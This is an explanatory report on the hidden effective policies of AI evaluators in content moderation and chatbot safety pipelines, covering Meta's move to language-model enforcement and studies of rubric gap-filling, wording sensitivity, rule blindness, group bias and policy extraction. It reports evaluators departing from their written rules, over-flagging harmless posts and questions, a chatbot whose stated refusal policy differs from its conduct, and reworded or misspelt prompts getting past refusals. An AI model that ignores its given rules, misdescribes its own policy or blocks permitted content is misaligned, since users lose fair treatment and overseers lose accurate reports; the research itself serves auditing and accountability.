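# Disclosing the Effective Policies of AI Evaluators in Moderation and Safety Pipelines

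## What is an AI evaluator's hidden policy?

An AI evaluator is an AI system that gives a verdict or score on content, a request, or the output of another AI system. Social media companies use AI evaluators to find posts that break their rules. AI developers use them to block dangerous requests to chatbots and to test and train the chatbots. People write rules for these evaluators, but the verdicts do not always follow them. An evaluator's effective policy is the pattern of verdicts it gives in practice. The people this policy affects can rarely see it, and the company that runs the evaluator may not know it either.

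### The kinds of evaluator

For most of the past decade, platforms have relied mainly on trained classifiers for moderation. Engineers train a classifier on examples that people have labelled, and it then scores how likely a new item is to belong to a category such as hate speech. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) recounts that platforms adopted classifiers quickly after Google announced in 2017 that it would train them to detect terrorist and extremist material.

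A guard model does a similar job for an AI system by labeling users' messages, or the system's replies before they are sent, as safe or unsafe. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) mention two guard models in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*. Meta's Llama Guard takes a list of safety categories as part of its input. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a whole written policy from the developer and returns a label with an explanation.

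An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that assesses an item according to written instructions. Developers use LLM judges to mark more test answers than any human team could. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training, and the training procedure then adjusts the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers.

These categories overlap. Developers steer gpt-oss-safeguard with written instructions, much as they would an LLM judge, and a platform that prompts a language model to moderate posts has replaced a classifier with an LLM judge.

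### From a post to a verdict

Suppose a woman posts a photograph of her dead cousin on Facebook and calls him "shaheed", an Arabic word whose several meanings include "martyr". According to Kayyali, Meta told its Oversight Board that this was the most moderated word on its platforms.

The platform first converts the photograph into a hash, a string of characters that works as a fingerprint, and finds no match among the hashes of known child abuse or terrorist material. Classifiers then score the post, and one of them returns, say, 0.7 for praise of terrorism. What happens next depends on the thresholds someone has set. Kayyali describes hate speech classifiers for which a moderately confident score sends a post to a human reviewer and only a very high one removes it automatically. If the thresholds here are 0.6 for review and 0.95 for removal, the woman's post goes to a reviewer.

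Language models are now used at several points in this pipeline. In January 2025, Meta said it had started using them to get a "second opinion" on some content before taking action. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports, citing one of the company's transparency reports, that Meta also uses them to take posts out of the review queue when it is sure there is no violation. If the post stays in the queue, a human reviewer or, increasingly, a language model decides whether it violates the rules. The woman sees only whether her post stayed up or was removed, and she can appeal a removal.

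Lowering the removal threshold from 0.95 to 0.65 can take down a post without any change to the written rules. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a move in the opposite direction, saying the company would tune its filters to "require much higher confidence before taking down content".

### From a chatbot request to a verdict

Suppose a man about to scrub his bathroom asks a chatbot which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. In one common arrangement, a guard model first labels the request. If the label is "unsafe", the man gets a refusal and the chatbot never generates a reply. If it is "safe", the chatbot generates a reply, which may itself be a refusal, and a guard model may check that reply before the man sees it.

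Other evaluators influenced the outcome before he typed anything. If the reward model gave low scores to every answer that mentioned toxic gas, training will have made the chatbot more likely to refuse. If an LLM judge marked such answers as harmful in tests before release, the developer may have chosen a more cautious version of the chatbot. The man cannot tell from the refusal which evaluator was responsible, and the developer might have to investigate to find out.

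### Four layers of policy

"Policy" can mean several things in these pipelines. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify (2025) describe a hierarchy of "policy artifacts" in content moderation, from platform-wide rules to policies for particular products to detailed guidelines for the people who label content. They treat a language model's prompt as a further artifact, distinct from the policy it is supposed to convey. The model's verdicts are another layer to keep separate from these.

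| Layer | On a social media platform | In a chatbot's safety pipeline | Who can usually read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Community standards | Usage policy | Anyone |
| Internal guidelines | Instructions for reviewers and annotators, with borderline cases | Instructions for labelling requests and answers | Staff and contractors |
| Operative instructions | Prompts, examples, thresholds, routing rules | Prompts, examples, risk categories, thresholds | The teams that build and run the system |
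| Effective policy | The verdicts on actual posts | The verdicts on actual requests and answers | Nobody directly; people have to infer it |

The written policy consists of the published rules and the internal guidelines. The effective policy, by contrast, is the function f that assigns a verdict f(x) in V to each item x in X, where X is the set of all items the evaluator could receive and V is the set of verdicts it could give, such as "leave up", "send to review" and "remove". For a classifier with score s(x) and thresholds a < b, f(x) is "leave up" when s(x) < a, "send to review" when a ≤ s(x) < b, and "remove" when s(x) ≥ b. An item is everything the evaluator receives, which may include the language, the account's history or the preceding conversation as well as the text.

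A language model can give different verdicts on the same item in different runs, so strictly speaking, f(x) is a probability distribution over verdicts. The function f also describes only one version of one system. Changing the model, the prompt or a threshold creates a new function, which may or may not agree with the old one on almost every item.

The written policy does not determine a verdict for every item. For many items it does, and any other verdict from the evaluator is an error. For many others the wording does not determine the verdict, and two careful readers would disagree. The evaluator still gives a verdict on those items, which in effect adds rules to the policy, and comparing these verdicts with the text cannot show whether they are right or wrong. A hidden policy therefore includes both departures from the written rules and additions to them.

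All of this applies to human reviewers too. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated share of Instagram views that went to adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better training and workflows for its reviewers, which affected how they labelled the samples behind the estimate, rather than to a change in what users posted.

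### Handing the rules to a language model

How the rules get into an evaluator affects what its operator could disclose. Palla and colleagues contrast two methods. In the older method, annotators label large numbers of posts according to the guidelines, and engineers train a classifier on the results. Training adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to fit the patterns in the labels. The classifier therefore contains the policy only as statistical patterns learned from the annotators' work, including their misreadings and disagreements. Relabelling old data when the guidelines change is often impractical, so labels based on the earlier rules can remain in the training set.

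In the newer approach, which the Spotify group calls policy-as-prompt, the operator puts the policy text in a language model's instructions, sometimes with examples of violating and acceptable posts. This approach needs no labelled training set, and the operator can change the rules by editing the prompt instead of retraining the model.

One annotator's mistake has little effect in a dataset with thousands of sound labels, but a prompt has to convey every nuance by itself. According to Palla and colleagues, the verdicts can shift when someone replaces paragraphs with bullet points or changes the punctuation. Neumann and colleagues explain that instructions to a language model come in a "prompt stack", in which those of the company that built the model take priority over those of the company that uses it. A moderation team that believes it is setting hard rules is therefore adding instructions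 that higher-priority ones may contradict. Neumann and colleagues conclude that writing prompts is not enough to govern a community, and that operators need at least to test how each prompt affects the verdicts.

In policy-as-prompt, the prompt is part of the operative instructions. It is written in ordinary prose, so an operator could easily publish it and readers could understand it, unlike a classifier's weights. But readers would learn only what the operator had asked for, and would still have to guess what the model does with the prompt.

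### Withheld or unknown

A policy can be hidden because an operator knows it but does not disclose it. Internal guidelines and thresholds are usually hidden this way, and prompts can be too. Neumann and colleagues note that some volunteer moderators may not want to disclose their instructions because they fear it would make circumvention easier. The operator already has the document and could disclose the policy by publishing it.

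A policy can also be hidden because nobody knows it, not even the operator. The operator can't publish such a policy until someone has done policy extraction, which means inferring readable rules from the evaluator's verdicts.

A company can test its evaluator without learning the evaluator's full policy. The usual method, as Palla and colleagues describe it, is to compare the model's verdicts with human labels or expert judgments. These tests are useful, but they mostly measure how often the evaluator is wrong. Suppose two evaluators each give the wrong verdict on one post in a hundred. One makes its errors roughly at random, while the other makes them almost entirely on posts in a single dialect. They have the same accuracy but very different policies, and the second applies a rule to speakers of that dialect that appears in no document. Kayyali thinks it highly unlikely that moderation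 errors fall evenly, because platforms built their tools around "average" users in the Global North. A company can learn more by breaking its figures down by language or topic, but only about the divisions it thought to check.

Human reviewers have unknown policies too. Thousands of contractors bring their own habits to the same guidelines, and no platform has a full description of what they do. But the quirks of individual reviewers partly cancel out, while an AI evaluator's habits apply to every item it handles, so the unknown part of its policy may do more harm. It is also easier to find, because a researcher can run the evaluator on a million test items and vary them one word at a time, which no human workforce would tolerate.

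### Meta's change of enforcement

These distinctions began to matter in practice for billions of people in March 2026, when Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" to enforce its rules on its apps and rely less on outside vendors. The announcement did not specify the technology, but Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools are built on large language models. Meta said the tools work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier systems covered around 80 languages. People would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those about appeals of disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

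In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta said its Community Standards would stay the same and that "the only thing changing is the way we enforce these policies." But a new evaluator brings a new effective policy, even if the published rules stay the same. As a safeguard, Meta compares each system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only when it consistently does better than existing methods. This sensibly makes those reviewers' reading of the rules the standard, but outsiders cannot see that reading either.

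*Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that language models at Meta have already taken over half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers, and that Meta plans to raise the share to 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. According to the report, Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, so the models may have learned those reviewers' habits along with the written rules. Meta had also reportedly been using Google's Gemini until it told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Such a switch can change verdicts, and therefore the effective policy, while the Community Standards, and conceivably even the prompts, stay the same. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that one insider complained of too little oversight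 for such a fast rollout.

Meta is also starting to use AI to help measure how much violating content remains on its platforms. If the measuring model has the same blind spots as the enforcing model, it won't count the violations that the enforcing model missed because of them.

In November 2026 Meta employees told the Guardian that the automated tools struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and removed legitimate posts. Some added that opaque systems can obscure contentious decisions, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary by the news site bdnews24. Meta denied any political bias, saying that "everyone on our platforms is subject to the same set of rules" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). It also said that the tools made fewer mistakes than human reviewers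 in its tests. The two sides were partly addressing different issues. Everyone can be subject to the same written rules while the verdicts affect groups differently, and only evidence about the verdicts could settle whether they do.

The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, raised this difficulty within about a week of the March announcement. They welcomed the possible gains, including fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in neglected languages. But in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues also worried about language models "effectively deciding what speech should stay on platforms", and they urged Meta to publish its test results.

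On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board opened an inquiry that is to produce guidance for the whole industry. Its call for comments, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), covers how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, how to give users more transparency, and how to test and audit the systems. The Board does not ask outright whether companies should publish their prompts or an account of how their models behave. It has had "early, confidential access" to the deployment of Meta's system, so its report may rest partly on information that users and outside researchers cannot check.

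## How far do AI evaluators depart from the rules they are given?

Most of the evidence about effective policies comes from experiments on language models, guard models and commercial moderation services that anyone can query. Outsiders cannot run such experiments on Meta's new moderation system. Researchers usually test the same item under two versions of a rule, or two versions of an item under the same rule. These tests can show that a kind of departure exists, but not how common it is on a particular platform, which has its own prompts, thresholds and posts.

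### Filling gaps in the rules

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring an answer. Many rubrics have no rule for resolving conflicts between criteria. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to get to campus. Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus, noting that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Answer B briefly recommends one option. Each answer passes two of the rubric's four criteria.

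| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first weighting, and B wins by the same margin under the second. The rubric permits both weightings, so it doesn't determine a winner. A judge that picks a winner anyway has decided for itself which criteria matter more. Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion" when the judge doesn't declare the premise it added.

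Let x list the differences between answers A and B, and let w list the weights, so that A's lead over B is the weighted sum w·x. By their definition, the rubric supports a winner only if w·x has the same sign for every permitted w. In the campus example, x is (+1, +1, −1, −1) and w·x ranges from −0.4 to +0.4, so the rubric supports neither answer.

The researchers built a test called TradeoffBench to measure how often judges pick unsupported winners. It contains 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks such as sums and unit conversions, with five pass-or-fail criteria. In 1,345 pairs the criteria conflict. Under the prompt's rules, the judge could name a winner only if one answer was better on some criterion and worse on none. Otherwise it had to call the pair equal or "underdetermined". The rules expressly banned weighting the criteria or counting which answer had won more of them. In the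 main test the judge received the correct result for each criterion instead of the answers, so it could not misread them.

Six open-weight models took this test without first reasoning step by step. All six judged every pair without a conflict correctly, but on pairs with a conflict they picked unsupported winners in 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B) of cases. Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the answers to see which choices were stable. In all 577 cases where a model picked the same answer both times, that answer had won more criteria, so the models were following the majority rule that the prompt had banned.

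That rule describes only part of the evaluators' behavior. The 577 stable choices make up about a quarter of the 2,233 unsupported verdicts in the original order. Many of the other verdicts depended on position. GLM-4-9B, for example, chose the answer in the same position both times for 766 pairs.

Step-by-step reasoning almost eliminated the problem when the judge had an explicit rule and correct criterion results. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning cannot recover a trade-off that the rubric's author left out. When GPT-6.1-sol, the most capable judge in the study, read the actual answers without a rule for trade-offs, it named a winner in 176 of 400 trials with conflicts. In 119 of those 176 trials, or 29.8% of all 400, it did not state the premise it had used. With the explicit rule, it named a winner in none of the 400.

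Reasoning models also scored answers on the criteria differently from people. Pan and colleagues took 23 real comparisons in which four human raters agreed that helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Even with the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid trials, and another reasoning model did so in 35 of 46. Every one of these verdicts followed the rule when it was applied to the model's own scores, which differed from the human raters' judgments.

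People differ in this way too. The same rule contradicted a human rater's overall choice in 0.6% of cases when applied to that rater's own criterion scores, and in 28.8% when applied to the average of other raters' scores. Some of the gap between a written rule and a verdict would therefore remain with any evaluator, human or AI.

### Reacting to wording

A judge should give the same verdict when only the wording of its policy changes, and it should be able to change its verdict when the policy's meaning changes. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested both requirements in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*. Their judges read a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then labelled the agent's behaviour safe or unsafe.

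The researchers rewrote the policy in three ways meant to preserve its meaning. They rearranged sentences, replaced phrases with equivalents ("must not" became "is prohibited from"), and moved exceptions into a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that a rewrite kept the same obligations, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default and threshold. The researchers also wrote a strict and a lenient version of the policy. Both covered the same risks, but the lenient one reserved the "unsafe" label for clearer and more serious violations.

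Weng and colleagues ran each prompt three times to measure how much the verdicts varied at random, then subtracted this variation from the share of verdicts that flipped after a rewrite. Without this correction, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like the least stable of the four main judges, even though most of its flips were random.

| Judge | Random variation | Extra flips after equivalent rewrites | Flips from strict to lenient policy | Policy Invariance Score |
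|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% | 0.03–0.41 |

The third column averages the three kinds of rewrite. Weng and colleagues report that the largest single effect was 9.1%, for DeepSeek-V3.2 after they moved the exceptions to the front. But their detailed results include an effect of 10.4%, for Gemini 3 Flash after they rearranged sentences.

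The judges reacted much more strongly to real policy changes than to cosmetic ones, although the paper concludes that they react to both "with comparable strength". Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts, several times as many as any equivalent rewrite, and 397 of the 398 flips went from unsafe to safe, as they should. Equivalent rewrites have a smaller effect, but it is still a practical problem because an operator that tidies up its prompt may unintentionally change several verdicts in every hundred.

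The Policy Invariance Score in the last column combines three measures:

PIS = max(0, 1 − 5 × [0.4Δ + 0.3(1 − R) + 0.3U])

Here Δ is the rate of extra flips after equivalent rewrites, with negative values counted as zero. R is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that went in the right direction. U is the share of all flips that occurred on clear-cut cases after an equivalent rewrite. For DeepSeek-V3.2, Δ is 0.035, R is 1 and U is 0.43, which gives about 0.28. The figure for Gemini 3 Flash is a range because the model often returned malformed answers. The lower end counts each malformed answer as a flip.

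The score should be interpreted with care. Most of the deduction comes from U, which is a share of flips, so a judge that rarely flips can still score badly. Weng and colleagues also chose the weights themselves and set the multiplier to 5 so that the worst judge would score near zero.

GPT-5.6-sol, a frontier model tested separately, illustrates the difficulty. Its verdicts flipped slightly less often under equivalent rewrites than under an unchanged prompt, where random variation flipped 6.3% of them. All of its strict-to-lenient flips went in the right direction. Yet it scored only 0.54, below the much smaller GPT-5.4-mini, because 31% of its flips fell on clear-cut cases. Given its low overall flip rate, those flips may be only random variation. If so, they would still matter to someone whose verdict depends on the run, but better drafting of the policy wouldn't fix them.

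A judge's stability also depends on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected of the four main judges under the first policy and the most affected under a second one.

Both the wording and the numbering of a rubric can affect an AI judge's scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) renumbered the levels of a scale but kept each level's definition, then converted the scores back to the original scale. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the converted scores never matched the originals more closely than a plain repeat of the test would have. The study also found consistent evidence that the numbering itself influenced judges.

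### Ignoring the rule

Some evaluators barely react when the rule changes. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) describes a case in which an organisation keeps personal data for 400 days although the rule requires deletion within 90. A guard model correctly flags the violation, but it also flags the case when the researchers replace the rule with an unrelated one or delete it.

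They call this "rule blindness" and found it in every guard model they tested. The explanation is simple for some models, such as Llama Guard 3, which, as they used it, looks for a fixed set of harms and never receives the rule. But one guard that does accept custom policies cited the position of the right clause 91% to 95% of the time, yet barely changed its verdict when the researchers swapped that clause for a permissive one. An operator that checked only the citations would believe the model was applying the policy.

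Ordinary accuracy tests can miss an evaluator's departures from its rules. Sadhu and colleagues examined seven public compliance benchmarks and found that a simple word-frequency model that never saw the rule could largely solve four of them. If the wording of a benchmark's scenarios reveals which ones are violations, an evaluator can score well without reading the policy.

In other experiments, evaluators were partly sensitive to the rules. *LPG* (2026) removed only the rule that each item had broken, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% with reasoning switched on. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model, did so in only 36%. A company that replaces a general model with a specialised guard may therefore get one that is less sensitive to the company's own rules.

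Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, went further and reversed the meaning of criteria for medical answers. The verdicts should have reversed too, but only 16.8% did for answers from one chatbot and 32.2% for answers from another. Their judge, Qwen2.5-7B, is small and old by current standards, and another small model wrote the reversed criteria, so these figures are probably a poor guide to the best current judges.

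Stronger models still make such mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) includes a case in which the rubric required output in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an English answer because it matched the language of the user's request. Matching the user's language is sensible in general, but here the model put that norm ahead of an explicit rule.

### Uneven errors across groups

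For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024, using text from four datasets already labelled for hate speech. The services came from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that offers Perspective.

The services had very different effective policies. On one collection of largely machine-generated statements, Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of the acceptable ones and missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Google's other service wrongly flagged 39.1% and missed 35.5%. It also flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people in that collection, although only 200 were toxic.

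This happened partly because the services treated group names as evidence of hate. Hartmann and colleagues replaced terms for dominant groups with terms for minorities in otherwise identical sentences. Terms for gay people raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect was small for some groups, and terms for Latino people mostly lowered the score. The researchers also examined a sample of false positives by hand. Depending on the service, dialect accounted for 1% to 7% of them and factual descriptions for 9% to 35%.

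These errors are disagreements with the labels in research datasets, which may differ from the services' own rules. Some providers don't clearly define their categories, so outsiders can't determine which verdicts would follow the rules. Customers can also choose their own thresholds, and Hartmann and colleagues think threshold settings caused some of the errors.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran a cleaner test on newer models. They filled in 421 sentence templates for each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Four language models classified the sentences, and each had an overall balanced accuracy above 95% (the average of its accuracy on hateful and on acceptable sentences). Yet Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about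 other groups. The gap for DeepSeek Flash was 4.4 points.

The models' explanations suggest what went wrong. Hy4 missed the version about women in 30 templates. In 22 of these, it treated the statement as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, yet it recognised an attack on a protected group in at least one other version of the same sentence. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. This is stronger evidence of a departure from the rules than the commercial audit provides, because these models were given the rule. The definition left out immigrants, and one model then missed more hate against them, as the text implied it should.

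Wang and Song also found that differences between groups in false positives mostly disappeared when the sentences were the same for every group, which is evidence against the common complaint that evaluators treat groups unequally. The apparent bias came largely from reclaimed slurs, which the test suite included only for some groups. The choice of test sentences may also explain part of the unevenness in other audits, but it can't explain the effect that Hartmann and colleagues found when they changed only the group's name.

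Nearly every system judges reclaimed slurs poorly. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compared the judgments of four moderation systems and four general-purpose models with those of people from the communities concerned, using 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 overall. For the slur against Black people, it was negative for almost every system. WildGuard, a guard model designed for chatbot conversations, flagged every reclaimed use.

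The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the annotators assumed that the author belonged to the community, which a moderation system often has no way to know. Still, some of the verdicts conflict with the system's own written policy. Llama Guard 3's policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people, which a reclaimed slur does not do, but the model frequently flagged reclaimed uses as hate.

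Chance and Chang then added a sentence to the policy of ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The added sentence therefore helped with reclaimed language but also made the model more lenient towards real abuse.

There is less evidence from languages other than English. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested open-source models and Perspective in several languages and found that, in every one, full automation would either remove a lot of acceptable content or miss much of the hate speech. Many false positives were rude posts that did not attack a protected group. In *SITO* (2026), researchers tested a commercial safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian.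 They knew of no earlier results for such a system in Ukrainian or Surzhyk, and the vendor had not measured how often the service flagged harmless text.

That missing figure matters because harmful messages are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 messages are harmful. A service that catches all 10 but wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 100 false alarms, so about 10 of every 11 flags will be wrong.

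### "Rules by the millions"

Legal scholars have tried to describe this gap by distinguishing rules from standards. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour is a rule, because lawmakers have decided in advance what counts as too fast. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because it leaves that decision to whoever applies it. Standards can be adapted to circumstances the drafters did not foresee, but they are less predictable than rules and give enforcers more power.

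*Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) argues that Facebook's written policy and its enforcement have moved in opposite directions. The hate speech policy grew from about 50 words in 2011 to 1,600 by the end of 2024, with definitions, examples and exceptions, then shrank to about 1,300 in 2025. Meanwhile, enforcement came to rely on AI, and increasingly on language models, which weigh context much as a judge applying a standard would. According to the paper, these models actually work through a vast number of tiny patterns learned in training, or "rules by the millions".

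Anyone can check the first half of this argument by comparing the old policy with the new one, which is plainly more rule-like.

The claim about enforcement has less support. In one small experiment, Keydar and colleagues gave Google's Gemini a short definition of hate speech and a statement that Jews own nearly every major television channel in the United States. Gemini classified the statement as hate speech. It classified the same statement as acceptable when they attributed it to the New York Times, and as hate speech when they attributed it to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The definition did not mention sources, so Gemini was relying on something outside the text. But they did not give Gemini Facebook's detailed policy, and three versions of one sentence cannot support their conclusion that the model reliably responds to relevant context and ignores noise. Weng and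 colleagues found that several judges react to irrelevant changes in a policy's wording.

Evaluators also don't consistently behave like someone applying a standard. Keydar and colleagues suggest that language models may recognise reclaimed uses of the slur against Black people, but Chance and Chang found some of the worst agreement on those uses. A guard model that gives the same verdict after someone deletes the rule is not weighing the rule's purposes. The models in TradeoffBench that counted criteria were applying a quite mechanical rule, though it was the wrong one.

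"Rules by the millions" is an analogy. Keydar and colleagues write that each learned pattern "functions like a micro-rule", but they did not identify or count any such rules, and they accept that nobody can see which pattern changed Gemini's verdict. A short, readable rule can still predict some of the behaviour of a system with billions of internal numbers, as the 577 majority-rule choices show. Only experiments can establish how much of an evaluator's behaviour such rules capture.

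## Can an evaluator's effective policy be extracted, and how accurate is the result?

Pan and colleagues could spot the banned majority rule in TradeoffBench because they had built the test around it, but policy extraction has to find rules that nobody suspected. The usual measure is fidelity, the share of items on which the extracted rules give the same verdict as the evaluator. In IBM's tests on two guard models, fidelity ranged from 57% to 98%, and the highest figures came from test sets of only harmful requests. Fidelity differs from accuracy because rules that perfectly describe a bad evaluator reproduce all its mistakes and so have a fidelity of 100%.

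### Asking the model

The easiest method is to prompt the evaluator to state its rules. Most guard models can't do this because they return only a label, but a general-purpose language model will usually describe a policy. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) tested whether four chatbots follow the policies they describe when deciding which requests to refuse, a decision guard models also make.

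Mittal asked each model about 45 categories of request, including hate speech, surveillance and risky financial advice. For each category, the model had to give its default response, list the conditions under which it refuses or complies, say whether framing such as a fictional setting matters, and complete a one-sentence policy statement. Another language model then sorted the answers by type. An "absolute" rule has no exceptions, a "conditional" rule names some, and an "adaptive" rule also depends on framing. Answers too vague to test were classed as "opaque".

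The models then received test prompts in fresh conversations, without any reminder of their stated rules. Mittal collected 47,496 responses and calculated a consistency score for each category:

consistency = items where the predicted and actual responses match ÷ items for which the rule makes a prediction

| Model | Absolute rules | Opaque answers | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 44% | 29% | 0.80 |
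| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 0% | 0.545 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76% | 0% | 0.294 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80% | 0% | 0.245 |

DeepSeek-V3.1's stated policy was to refuse all requests for religious proselytising, but it then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism and complied with all ten test items in that category. The most consistent model, o4-mini, gave no usable policy for 13 of the 45 categories. When Mittal asked about its policy on hate speech, it replied that it couldn't share that.

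The scores are hard to interpret. All 14,072 mismatches came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful prompts and reworded versions of them, and every testable type of rule predicts a refusal on every SORRY-Bench prompt. The score therefore mostly measures how often a model refuses, and a model that refused everything would score well no matter how it described its exceptions. Mittal also acknowledges that the five questions may push models towards firmer commitments than they would otherwise make. All four models date from 2024 or 2025 and are far behind today's best, so the scores are a poor guide to how well a current model would describe itself.

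The rewording results suggest a deeper problem with asking a model for its policy, because the answer may omit rules the model follows in practice. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the original harmful prompts but only 23% of the reworded ones, which included dialect, misspellings and translations. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, which looked for a list of refusal phrases and could have missed refusals in other languages. But a model that refuses a request in standard English and grants it in misspelt English has, in effect, a rule about spelling, and it is unlikely to mention that rule when asked.

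### Inferring rules from verdicts

Researchers can run the evaluator on many items and look for rules that reproduce its verdicts, instead of trusting its self-description. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) at IBM Research developed a two-part method for this in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*. CLoVE explains single verdicts, and GloVE merges the explanations into one list of rules.

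Suppose someone asks how to cut off the heads of some fish they are cooking, and the guard model wrongly labels the question harmful. CLoVE explains the verdict in three steps:

1. A separate language model argues for each possible verdict and condenses the arguments into short concepts. For "harmful" it produces "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery". For "harmless" it produces "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry".
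2. LIME, an established technique that removes words and observes how the verdict changes, finds the words that mattered most. Here "cut off" pushed the guard towards "harmful", while "fish" and "cooking" pushed it towards "harmless".
3. A language model acting as verifier discards any concept that these words don't support.

The resulting explanation is that the question is harmful BECAUSE of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, DESPITE the culinary context and genuine inquiry. The DESPITE clause is useful to an operator because it suggests which exception the policy is missing.

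GloVE starts with a network of thousands of such concepts. Each concept belongs to one verdict and is linked to the opposing concepts from the same explanation. The algorithm picks a group of similar concepts, such as "cutting off heads" and "stabbing", and a language model proposes labels for the group, such as "physical violence". A fact-checking tool called FactReasoner selects the label implied by the most concepts in the group. The label replaces the group and keeps its links, and the process repeats until the network is small enough to read. Each remaining concept becomes a rule, such as "harmful IF physical violence DESPITE culinary context".

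To measure fidelity, Gajcin and colleagues applied the rules to n items and compared the results with the guard's verdicts:

Fidelity = (1/n) Σ 1[M(xᵢ) = R(xᵢ)]

Here M(xᵢ) is the guard's verdict on item i, R(xᵢ) is the verdict the rules give, and the bracket equals 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 otherwise. The experiments tested IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard, and compared GloVE with GELPE, an older method that builds a decision tree from individual words.

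| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | Llama Guard: GloVE | Llama Guard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
| OpenAIMod | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% |
| AgentHarm | 88% | 61% | 93% | 97% |
| HarmBench | 98% | 34% | 97% | 99% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% | 22% | 97% | 99% |

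The highest fidelity figures, for HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, are the least informative because both datasets consist of harmful requests. A working guard flags nearly all of them, so the single rule "flag everything" would predict its verdicts almost as well. On the first four datasets, which also contain harmless items, GloVE's fidelity was between 57% and 84%, compared with about 50% for random guessing between two verdicts.

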